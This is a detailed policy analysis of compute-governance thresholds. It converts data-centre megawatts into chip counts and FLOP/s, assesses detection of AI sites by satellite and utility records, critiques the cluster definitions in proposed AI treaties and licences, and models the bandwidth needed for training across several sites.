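To compare a megawatt threshold with a threshold in chips or FLOP/s, regulators need to know how much power a data center uses per chip. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Its server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, because it also contains general-purpose processors, memory, network cards and fans. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power for the whole site, then by 1.2 for the large cloud companies or 1.4 for other operators to add cooling and losses at peak demand.

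| What is counted for 1,000 H100s | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Chips alone | 0.70 |
| Servers | 1.28 |
| All IT equipment | 1.45 |
| Facility, with an overhead of 1.2 | 1.74 |
| Facility, with an overhead of 1.4 | 2.03 |

As a rough check, Colossus's estimated 300 megawatts works out to 1.5 megawatts per 1,000 chips, close to the figure for IT equipment.

A 100-megawatt facility can therefore hold between 49,000 and 57,000 H100s, depending on its overhead. A site with 50,000 draws 87 megawatts with the lower overhead and 102 with the higher one, so the same machines can fall on either side of a 100-megawatt threshold. Under the July 2025 order, the less efficient operator gets the benefits. A licensing requirement with the same threshold would exempt the more efficient operator, which would at least reward saving electricity. A threshold based on IT power would treat the two alike, but the utility's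 meter usually measures the whole facility, so an inspector would need readings from inside the building.

The next table repeats the conversion for newer chips at the lower overhead. The liquid-cooled version of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation between the H100 and the Rubin, draws up to 1,200 watts per chip. Multiplying this by Epoch AI's combined factor of 1.74 gives 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. For the Rubin, the calculation treats NVIDIA's specified 100 megawatts for 40,000 chips as IT power. If that figure already includes cooling, the last row should be a fifth higher.

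| Chip | Chips in a 100-megawatt facility | Peak at FP16 (FLOP/s) | Peak at dense FP8 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 57,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Rubin | 33,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |

A 100-megawatt facility holds fewer chips with each generation, but its computing capacity more than doubles at FP16 from the H100 to the Rubin and rises fivefold at FP8. Filled with H100s, it reaches about half of the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s at FP16 and slightly exceeds it at FP8. With Rubin chips, 75 megawatts is enough to reach the threshold at FP16.

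Actual sites show the same growth in computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents (measured by dense FP8 speed) on 237 megawatts of IT power, or 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in late 2028, or 2,290 per megawatt.

As chips improve, a limit in FLOP/s covers smaller and smaller buildings. A limit in megawatts keeps covering buildings of the same size, but the sites just below it gain computing power each year. Megawatts suit a law meant to track the biggest industrial sites, but a law about what a site can train would need its megawatt limit lowered regularly. A law tracking the biggest sites would also need some revision, because Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading clusters doubled every year.

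### What an outsider can see

Unlike a chip count, evidence of a site's power demand is available to an authority without the owner's help. A large site needs a grid connection, so the utility knows how much capacity the owner requested. In the United States, a large site also normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application often lists their number and capacity. Local governments publish many of these documents.

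Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment along with rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found a large area of cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

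They then estimate the power. From the size of the cooling units and the number and diameter of their fans, a model gives the capacity of each unit:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies. On one building at Google's Omaha site, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans of 5.5 metres each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

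Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, so an estimate of 100 megawatts usually means a true value between 71 and 140. That is precise enough to choose sites to inspect, but not to prove that a site exceeds 100 megawatts. Errors can also be larger. The model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

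Indicators of a data centre's power demand can be misleading. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Estimates based on backup generators can be too low, increasingly so at the largest sites. Connection requests can overstate demand, and FERC worries about speculative and duplicate requests, which inflate forecasts. An official who built a register from the queue for grid connections would have to remove many sites that nobody will build.

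Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI is a small private group that concentrates on the largest sites, mostly American ones. A government that could order utilities to provide their records should achieve better coverage.

### Detection above and below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outside detection stops working at about 10 megawatts. They equate this with 10,000 H100-equivalents, using a rounder conversion than the one above. Satellite images reliably reveal larger facilities if nobody is trying to hide them, but the chance of detection drops sharply below that size.

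In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a test, it identified every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore does not show whether the program can recognise sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

The engineering explains the result better than the small sample does. Cooling towers are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI facility fits on about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. At 1 megawatt an operator uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts the installation fits into a 12-metre container with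 an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

Electricity records also become less useful for finding data centres as the power threshold falls. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but there are many more small steady loads than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency could inspect every site above 10 megawatts within a few years.

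Koopmanschap and Barten list several weaknesses in the 10-megawatt figure. It rests on a single open analysis, which shows that detection works at that size but does not prove that it must fail at smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities with unpublished methods. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, since an owner can generate power on site or choose a building that looks like something else. In that case, they write, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

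Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips Epoch AI has counted, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Better chips weaken the finding further, because a site's visibility depends on its heat and not on its computing. A 10-megawatt facility with Rubin chips would hold about 3,300 of them, or 29,000 H100-equivalents by FP8 speed. Running at a third of its peak, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, the 2023 order's threshold for models, in about 60 days at FP8 or 260 days at FP16. A barely visible site could therefore train a model at that threshold within a year. A law on AI sites that needs outside detection to check owners' reports could not set its threshold much below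 10 megawatts, and even that would miss some sites that matter.

### What the meter does not show

Electricity use alone does little to distinguish AI chips from other equipment. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock, as data centres do. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A law requiring an AI licence for every site above 100 megawatts would also cover factories, so it would need a second condition about use or equipment.

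The July 2025 order adds a condition on use, which works because applicants want to prove that they meet it. For a licence, a condition on equipment is better, because equipment changes less quickly than use. The Senate bill's test of rack power and liquid cooling is a start. The chip list that MIRI proposed would be more exact, and an inspector who had found a site by its electrical load could ask for that list.

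Power is even less help in telling training from inference, since the same chips do both. Satellite images often don't show who is using a site, because AI companies rent machines from cloud companies under secret agreements. Closer measurement of power might help, since training makes thousands of chips pause and resume together, which causes sharp swings in demand. FERC has asked whether grid operators need instruments fast enough to record such swings, although its concern is grid stability. Data center operators could smooth the swings with batteries, however. The 2025 order avoids the problem by treating training and inference alike.

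## Proposed treaties and licences: limits on cluster speed, chip number and network connection

The July 2025 order could treat training and inference alike because it only offered help to owners. Proposals to ban dangerous AI usually separate the two, because they would stop companies from training more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. Three of these proposals limit computing speed as well as the size of training runs. The speed limits range from 16 H100s to about 100,000.

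### Limits on speed

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to prevent anyone, for at least 20 years, from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025), an essay by a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes closing the "gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

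*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* each propose a cluster speed above which a licence is required and a higher speed that nobody may exceed. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, list these speeds as 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path* and 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for *Keep the Future Human*. For both, they list a licence or registration requirement for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table below gives each training limit divided by the matching speed.

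| Text and level | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100s at FP16 | Training run (FLOP) | Time needed at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ | 101 | 10²⁵ | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 10²⁷ | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 10¹⁸ | 1,010 | 10²⁵ | 116 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 10²⁷ | 116 days |
| Order 14110, report | 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days |

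Within each proposal, both levels give the same time. The authors may therefore have started from the training limits and worked out the speeds with a simple formula:

speed limit = training limit ÷ time the authority wants to gain

On this reading, a speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden training run. Under *A Narrow Path*, such a run would take more than three years on the largest legal cluster, or almost ten at a third of full speed. The plan is meant to last 20 years, so a company could still finish the run before it ends, and the speed limit depends on inspections to prevent that.

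The licence level in *A Narrow Path* is low for current hardware. A single Vera Rubin rack runs at 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at FP16 and would need a licence. The ban would begin at 35 racks, or at eight if officials counted dense FP8 speed.

An earlier paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with an exception for one secure international research consortium, and reviewing runs between a lower "danger threshold" and the ban. It argued that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The later plan sets the threshold for its ban a thousand times higher.

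Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the same number as the 2023 order's threshold, but it restricts how fast a finished system may run, while the order counted the hardware at a site. Keep the Future Human treats a system's running speed as roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This is simple when one system works on one problem, but harder to apply to a cloud site of 10²¹ FLOP/s that answers a million unrelated customers. The essay counts a computation towards an output if it could have affected that output, and does not allow two computations to be treated as independent without a clear reason. An owner who could show that one customer's requests never influence another's might therefore be allowed a site ten times as fast as the limit. A cap on hardware would be easier to check, but it would also prevent this kind of ordinary cloud service.

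### The covered chip cluster

The strictest of the three proposals is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also bring every "covered chip cluster" into facilities that governments have declared to an international technical body, where inspectors would monitor the chips continuously.

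A group of AI chips is a covered chip cluster if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is the fast memory attached to the chips. Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

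Sixteen H100s have a peak capacity of 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ is about 6,300 times higher. (The TPP of a single H100 is also 15,824.)

The draft accepts either FP16 speed or TPP as the measure of an H100-equivalent, although the two diverge for newer chips. It then measures a cluster's capacity by the sum of its chips' TPP, which puts the threshold at 253,184. Two Rubin GPUs have a combined TPP of 280,000, so one of NVIDIA's two-GPU "superchip" modules would be a covered chip cluster. Measured by FP16 speed, it would take four GPUs, a full tray, to reach the threshold.

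### The memory test

Memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and fits in the memory of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues write that memory matters less overall than the number of operations per second, but they included it to prevent illicit distributed training, which spreads one training run over several groups of chips.

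The memory test matters most for slow chips with a lot of memory. If a chip had the 80 gigabytes of an H100 but only the speed of the H20, NVIDIA's chip for the Chinese market, an owner could have 106 such chips before passing the limit on computing capacity, but only 16 before passing the memory limit.

The memory test makes no difference for Rubin GPUs, because two of them exceed the capacity limit and it takes five to exceed 1,280 gigabytes. An appendix on finding chips repeats the definition without the memory test. An official who relied on the appendix would miss the clusters of slow chips that the test is meant to cover.

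### Where the wording reaches too far

The draft gives three servers with eight H100s each, "residing in the same building", as an example of a covered chip cluster. It has no condition about ownership, so if three companies each rent space for one such server in the same commercial data centre, the literal definition covers all 24 H100s, although no one company's server would be covered alone.

The definition of an AI chip also includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. According to the commentary, nobody would cross the line with a few old gaming consoles, which is true of the capacity limit. But if gaming cards count as AI chips, a student residence with 54 cards of 24 gigabytes each would pass the memory limit, since together they have 1,296 gigabytes. The proposal leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

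Another passage in the commentary extends the agreement to any chips that someone could configure for training or running AI, if their total capacity is above the limit. The rack of ordinary servers in the earlier export-control example had 80 teraflops at 64 bits, a TPP of 5,120. Fifty of those racks would exceed the limit of 253,184, so on this reading a medium-sized cloud data centre without any AI chips would need monitoring. The operative text refers only to AI chips and is easier to defend.

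The definition also contains a grammatical slip. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which literally includes any 17 H100s in the world, even if they are not connected. This cannot be the intended meaning, because another article lets owners keep smaller stocks as long as they do not aggregate or network them.

### "And" against "or"

The 2023 order joined its conditions with "and", so chips counted together only if they were in one datacenter and had fast links, whereas the draft treaty uses "or". A company with four rooms, A to D, each holding ten H100s, can serve as an example for comparing the two.

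| Pair | Same building? | Link (Gbit/s) | Same task? | One cluster under the order's conditions? | One cluster under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| B and C | No | 400 | No | No | Yes |
| C and D | No | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

Every pair of rooms fails at least one of the order's conditions, so the rooms would count as four clusters of ten chips under the order. The draft would cover all four rooms, because every pair meets one of its conditions and has 20 chips.

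The draft has no equivalent of the order's word "transitively", so it leaves open whether a chain of such pairs counts as one cluster. With six H100s in each room, a pair of rooms would have 12 chips and not be covered, while a chain of four rooms would have 24 and be covered if it counted as one cluster.

Forty H100s are far below the order's capacity threshold, so the effect of "and" is clearer with 40,000 H100s in each room. The company would then have a total capacity of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but under the order it would have four clusters of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s each and would not have to report them. Under a law with the same threshold that used "or" and counted chains, it would have one cluster and would have to report it.

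Rooms A and B could hardly train a large model together over a 10 Gbit/s link, so the order gives the right result for the machines as they stand. But the owner could replace the cable in a day. This is acceptable for a register, because the owner would have to report the new cluster. The treaty is meant to prevent the act itself, so what the owner could quickly build matters more than what is there during an inspection.

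The draft's condition on shared workloads is the hardest to check. It has no minimum speed, so it covers chips that work together over an ordinary internet connection, and the only evidence may be in the operator's logs. The 25 Gbit/s condition is easier to check but can cover chips that never work together. For example, two universities with ten H100s each would together have one covered cluster if a 100 Gbit/s research line connected their machines.

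### Why sixteen

One reason the commentary gives for the number is the time that training would take. Sixteen H100s at FP8, used at half their rated speed, perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore reach the level at which the treaty requires approval, but reaching the level at which it bans training would be impractical. The reasoning is the same as for the speed formula, but the training limit is a thousand times lower than the 10²⁷ in the two other proposals.

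Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The proposal sets the network threshold at 25 Gbit/s because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so a household would not meet the condition by accident.

They also considered how easily officials could find the chips. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They describe 16 chips as a challenging limit, chosen partly because lower limits would be even less feasible, but concede that it might have to fall to eight. If the rule covered clusters of more than eight chips, an owner could keep one standard H100 server, which has eight, but not two.

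Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for models, so one could object that they are harmless. The paper responds with the argument MIRI gave the Bureau, that a given capability needs less computation over time, and estimates that the amount falls to about a third each year. If that continued for eight years, 16 H100s could do what a cluster at the order's threshold does today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Without that restriction, the paper argues, the limit would have to fall every year until it reached consumer computers, and monitoring those might be impossible and would be wrong.

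A reader commenting on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* similarly said the plan's main weakness was that rules on large data centres do not easily stop progress in algorithms. Without a rule on research, a limit on cluster speed works only for a limited time, and a rule on research is much harder to enforce than a rule on chips.

The treaty can adapt faster than the American rules could. The head of its technical body may immediately change the size at which it covers a cluster if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. An owner of 12 H100s could suddenly come under the treaty, which conflicts with the principle that owners should know in advance whether a law applies to them.

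Running models may also become a reason for low limits. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, would let people run existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once somebody had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it. The memory test would then become the more important test, because it measures more directly which models a group of chips can hold.

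### Fixed groups of chips

All these definitions group chips into clusters based on the network the owner has built. Some researchers would restrict the network itself, so that chips could exchange data at full speed within a fixed group but only slowly with chips outside it. The law would then treat each group as one cluster.

Slow links out of a group of chips hinder training much more than inference. Suppose two racks training one model must exchange a terabyte of results before they can continue. This takes five seconds at 1,600 Gbit/s, the speed of the network adapters that NVIDIA provides for each Rubin GPU, and more than five minutes at 25 Gbit/s. A customer's question and the model's answer are usually a few kilobytes of text, which either link carries almost instantly. An owner could serve many customers from a large site filled with such groups, as long as the model fits into one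 group.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build this. A law could require data centres to use slow cables between groups. Existing equipment would suffice, but inspectors would have to check the cables, install cameras and seal the enclosures so that nobody could rewire the site after a visit. Alternatively, chip makers could use firmware or circuitry to limit how many other chips each chip can connect to, or to cap the speed of its external connections. That would be harder to undo, but would probably require years of development and the manufacturers' cooperation.

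Keep the Future Human includes a related idea in which chips would connect only to partners on an approved list, to keep a model from running faster than a regulator allows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware controls able to withstand a state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate.

A site with 102,400 H100s in 6,400 groups of 16 would have a total capacity of just over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the links between groups ran at 25 Gbit/s, the order would treat the site as 6,400 separate clusters, each too small to report. The MIRI draft would still cover the site because the chips are in one place. Its technical body could also require slow links between chips in a monitored facility as a condition of operation, to tell inference from training. A law based on fixed groups would permit the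 site but penalise the owner for connecting the groups.

The size of the group determines what such a law can prevent. NVIDIA's Rubin rack is already a natural group of 72 GPUs. At a third of its dense FP8 speed, one rack would take seven and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only 28 days to perform 10²⁴. It would therefore be a reasonable group under the order's 10²⁶ threshold for models, but much too large under the MIRI treaty's ban at 10²⁴. Groups of 16 H100s would fit the treaty, but could not hold a model that needs more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

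Al Ramiah and colleagues advise against relying on this method alone, because it doesn't limit how long a group runs and smaller sites can be combined to do the work of a larger one. They recommend adding measures that track total computation over time, since such evasion would otherwise be hard to detect.

### What a low limit costs

The order asked the owner of a 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster for a few lines. The MIRI draft would ask far more of the owner of 17 H100s:

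- The owner's government registers the type, number, serial numbers and links of the chips within 120 days, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Moving a chip requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.
- A broken chip counts as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would usually have to move their machines to somebody else's building, though they would still own them and could use them remotely. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. The proposal describes this as not overly onerous, because many companies already rent computers in the cloud. That is fair for a software company, but a hospital that bought its own machines to keep patient records on the premises would lose that benefit.

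The MIRI treaty would affect universities early. The smallest sites that Clymer's program missed in satellite images drew 0.5 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that one was a small university cluster. At their rounded rate of one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, 0.5 megawatts would power about 500 H100s, which is 31 times the MIRI limit but half the licence level in *Keep the Future Human*. The treaty's exceptions for training in fields such as medical technology relax only the limits on training runs, so the university still could not keep the chips on campus.

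Inspectors are the other large cost. A post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so a thousand scattered sites with one post each would need 5,000 inspectors. The proposal reduces that number by consolidating the sites, which would require owners to move their hardware.

Enforcing a limit of 10,000 H100s would require a survey of large buildings. Under a limit of 16, officials would also have to find small clusters that neither satellites nor power records would reveal. For these, Scher and colleagues rely on compulsory reports, payments to owners who come forward, stings in which police pose as chip dealers, and surveillance of the black market. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

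The authors accept wrongly including thousands of laboratories as a small error because they believe that a single missed project could lead to human extinction, and they consider even a 10 per cent chance of that unacceptable. This reverses the usual rule that a heavier duty needs a narrower definition, but it is consistent if the danger is as great as they think.

The choice of 10²⁴ FLOP is the weaker step. The paper counts between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that level by mid-2025, and it treats existing models as safe to use. Its limit includes a margin for better algorithms, but the size of that margin is a guess. If governments set the ban at 10²⁶ instead and still wanted two years' warning, the formula would give a limit of about 1,600 H100s. Few university departments own that many, but a site of that size would still be too small to find reliably from outside.

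A treaty could also begin with a high limit and lower it. The schedule in the draft's appendix would place clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. But the main text gives governments 120 days for all of them. The slower timetable is more realistic for small clusters, but the draft warns that delay gives a state more time to hide its chips.

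## Training runs that span several sites

Executive Order 14110 counted machines as one cluster only if they were in "a single datacenter". In December 2023, weeks after the order, Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several datacenters. Since then, other companies have begun connecting sites hundreds of kilometres apart, mainly because no single place has enough land and electricity.

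### What the companies have disclosed

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Very fast links connected the chips inside each SuperPod, and Google's ordinary network connected the SuperPods to each other. Google did not disclose the number of sites or the distances between them, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* pointed out in March 2025.

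To train the next generation, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google combined several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs in "multiple datacenters", again without giving distances or link speeds. The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the run computing, and Google attributed the rest to recovery from hardware failures. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97 per cent for the first Gemini, which ran at a smaller scale. Google does not attribute any of the loss to distance, but the 93.4 per cent may include time that chips spent waiting for data within a step.

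Outside analyses leave it uncertain whether Gemini 2.5 was trained on one campus or several. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI estimated from the probable size of the training run that it used between two and 20 pods. Epoch suspects that the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's New Albany campus. The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis describes a more spread-out group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska. Three are about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, a fourth is about 50 miles (80 km) away, and Google is upgrading their fibre links.

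Microsoft has disclosed more about its locations than about its training runs. Its Fairwater site near Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and is directly linked to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each site as one cluster of Blackwell GPUs, on a network that can join hundreds of thousands of them at 800 Gbit/s per GPU. Microsoft connects its sites through a dedicated optical network with 120,000 miles of fibre, which it calls the AI WAN (wide area network). It has not published the capacity of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

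In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the Azure manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The article explains what Microsoft built the sites to do but does not name a model that the company or a customer has trained across them.

The smallest case is the best documented. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across four US regions connected by links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the team divided the work among eight groups of chips, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains.

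| Case | Distance between sites | Link between sites | Chips | What the company trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Not published | Not published | Several pods of 4,096 TPUs | Gemini Ultra |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Not published | Not published | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Gemini 2.5 |
| Fairwater, 2025 | About 1,100 km | Not published | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | No model named |
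| Google DeepMind's test, 2026 | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | Not published for this run | A 12-billion-parameter model |

### What the sites send each other

Companies usually split a training run between sites by splitting the data, a method called data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and every training step then has four stages:

1. Each site receives its own share of a large batch of training data.
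2. Its chips process that share and calculate a gradient, which is one number per parameter showing how to change it.
3. The sites send each other their gradients and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy, so that all the copies stay identical.

Only the third stage uses the link between sites. The amount of data it sends depends on the number of parameters, not on the number of chips or the batch size. A company that doubles the chips at both sites and the training data per step sends no more over the link than before.

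Inside a site, chips also split up single layers of the model and even single multiplications, so they must exchange partial results many times in each step, and the distance between them matters a great deal. Microsoft gave the Fairwater buildings two storeys to shorten the cables, and Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* notes that even tens of metres of extra fibre cause a measurable delay. The usual design therefore keeps each copy of the model at one site and sends only gradients between sites.

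A model with a trillion parameters might be trained at two equal sites 1,100 km apart, with 5 seconds of computing per step. If each number in the gradient has 16 bits, each site must send the other 16 terabits per step. A signal in ordinary fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it arrives after about 5.5 milliseconds. The time to send 16 terabits depends on the capacity of the link. The table assumes the chips wait for the exchange to finish.

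| Link between the sites | Time to send 16 terabits (seconds) | Signal delay (seconds) | Length of a step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Gbit/s | 53.3 | 0.0055 | 58.3 |
| 6,400 Gbit/s | 2.5 | 0.0055 | 7.5 |
| 51,200 Gbit/s (one fibre pair) | 0.31 | 0.0055 | 5.3 |
| 102,400 Gbit/s (two fibre pairs) | 0.16 | 0.0055 | 5.2 |

Epoch AI assumes that a fibre pair carries 64 channels at 800 Gbit/s each. On that assumption, exchanging data between the sites over two pairs lengthens the run by about 3 per cent. Moving the sites from 1,100 km apart to 24 km apart would shorten each step by a tenth of a per cent. With a 300 Gbit/s link, the run would take almost 12 times as long as the computing alone, whatever the distance between the sites.

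Distance between sites used to matter more because training steps were shorter. Larger models are trained on larger batches, which take longer to process, and a delay of a few milliseconds is a small part of a step that lasts seconds. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation by the fibre maker Corning, reports that delay over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce chip utilization. But it simulated models of 13 and 175 billion parameters, well below the trillion it gives for the current generation, and smaller models generally have shorter steps. Corning also compared ordinary fibre with a hollow type that carries signals faster, and it has a commercial interest in that comparison.

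Google DeepMind's 2026 method relaxes the third stage. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and sends only one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps. Ordinary processors merge the fragments in the background while the AI chips keep working. For a model of 5 billion parameters trained at eight datacenters with one-second steps, the team calculated that keeping the chips busy 90 per cent of the time takes 183 Gbit/s with conventional training and 3 Gbit/s with the new method.

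In tests with up to 9 billion parameters, the models performed about as well as those trained conventionally. The team reported that its 12-billion-parameter run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. It called the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve enough capacity in advance. Nobody has published a frontier model trained this way.

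Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is even easier to divide between sites. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 GPUs in one datacenter trained a 9-billion-parameter model while eight GPUs in another generated the attempts. The second site needed only a fresh copy of the model's weights at each step. Sending the weights over the slow link once per step, then copying them within the second site, cut the time per step from 68 seconds to 60.

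### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI studied how far apart sites could be and still train a model together using conventional data parallelism. Utilities struggle to supply several gigawatts in one place, and a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid can take over 55 months. Epoch AI therefore looked at existing gas power plants and found 23 in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. Its hypothetical design places a datacenter beside each plant and connects the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

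Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and house about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. Their peak capacity would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at FP8, or 200 times the order's threshold for clusters. In 100 days at 30 per cent of peak, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI called the largest training run to date.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per step, which gives 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds. It then set a limit of 250 milliseconds on the exchange, so that the run would last at most 5 per cent longer than at a single site:

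- The gradient is 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1.15 million gigabits.
- A link of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites carries it in about 190 milliseconds.
- The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit. The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But its fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. Epoch AI concluded that the design is technically feasible and that problems with power are unlikely to slow AI development much.

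The weakest assumption is the batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, a model learns little more from a larger batch, and Epoch AI extrapolated this limit from published experiments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used at most 63 million tokens per step for its V3 model. If that were the limit here, a 100-day run would have steps of 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would lengthen each one by about 80 per cent. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone would still add 9 per cent. Whether a ring this long is feasible depends on how models learn at a scale that nobody has tried.

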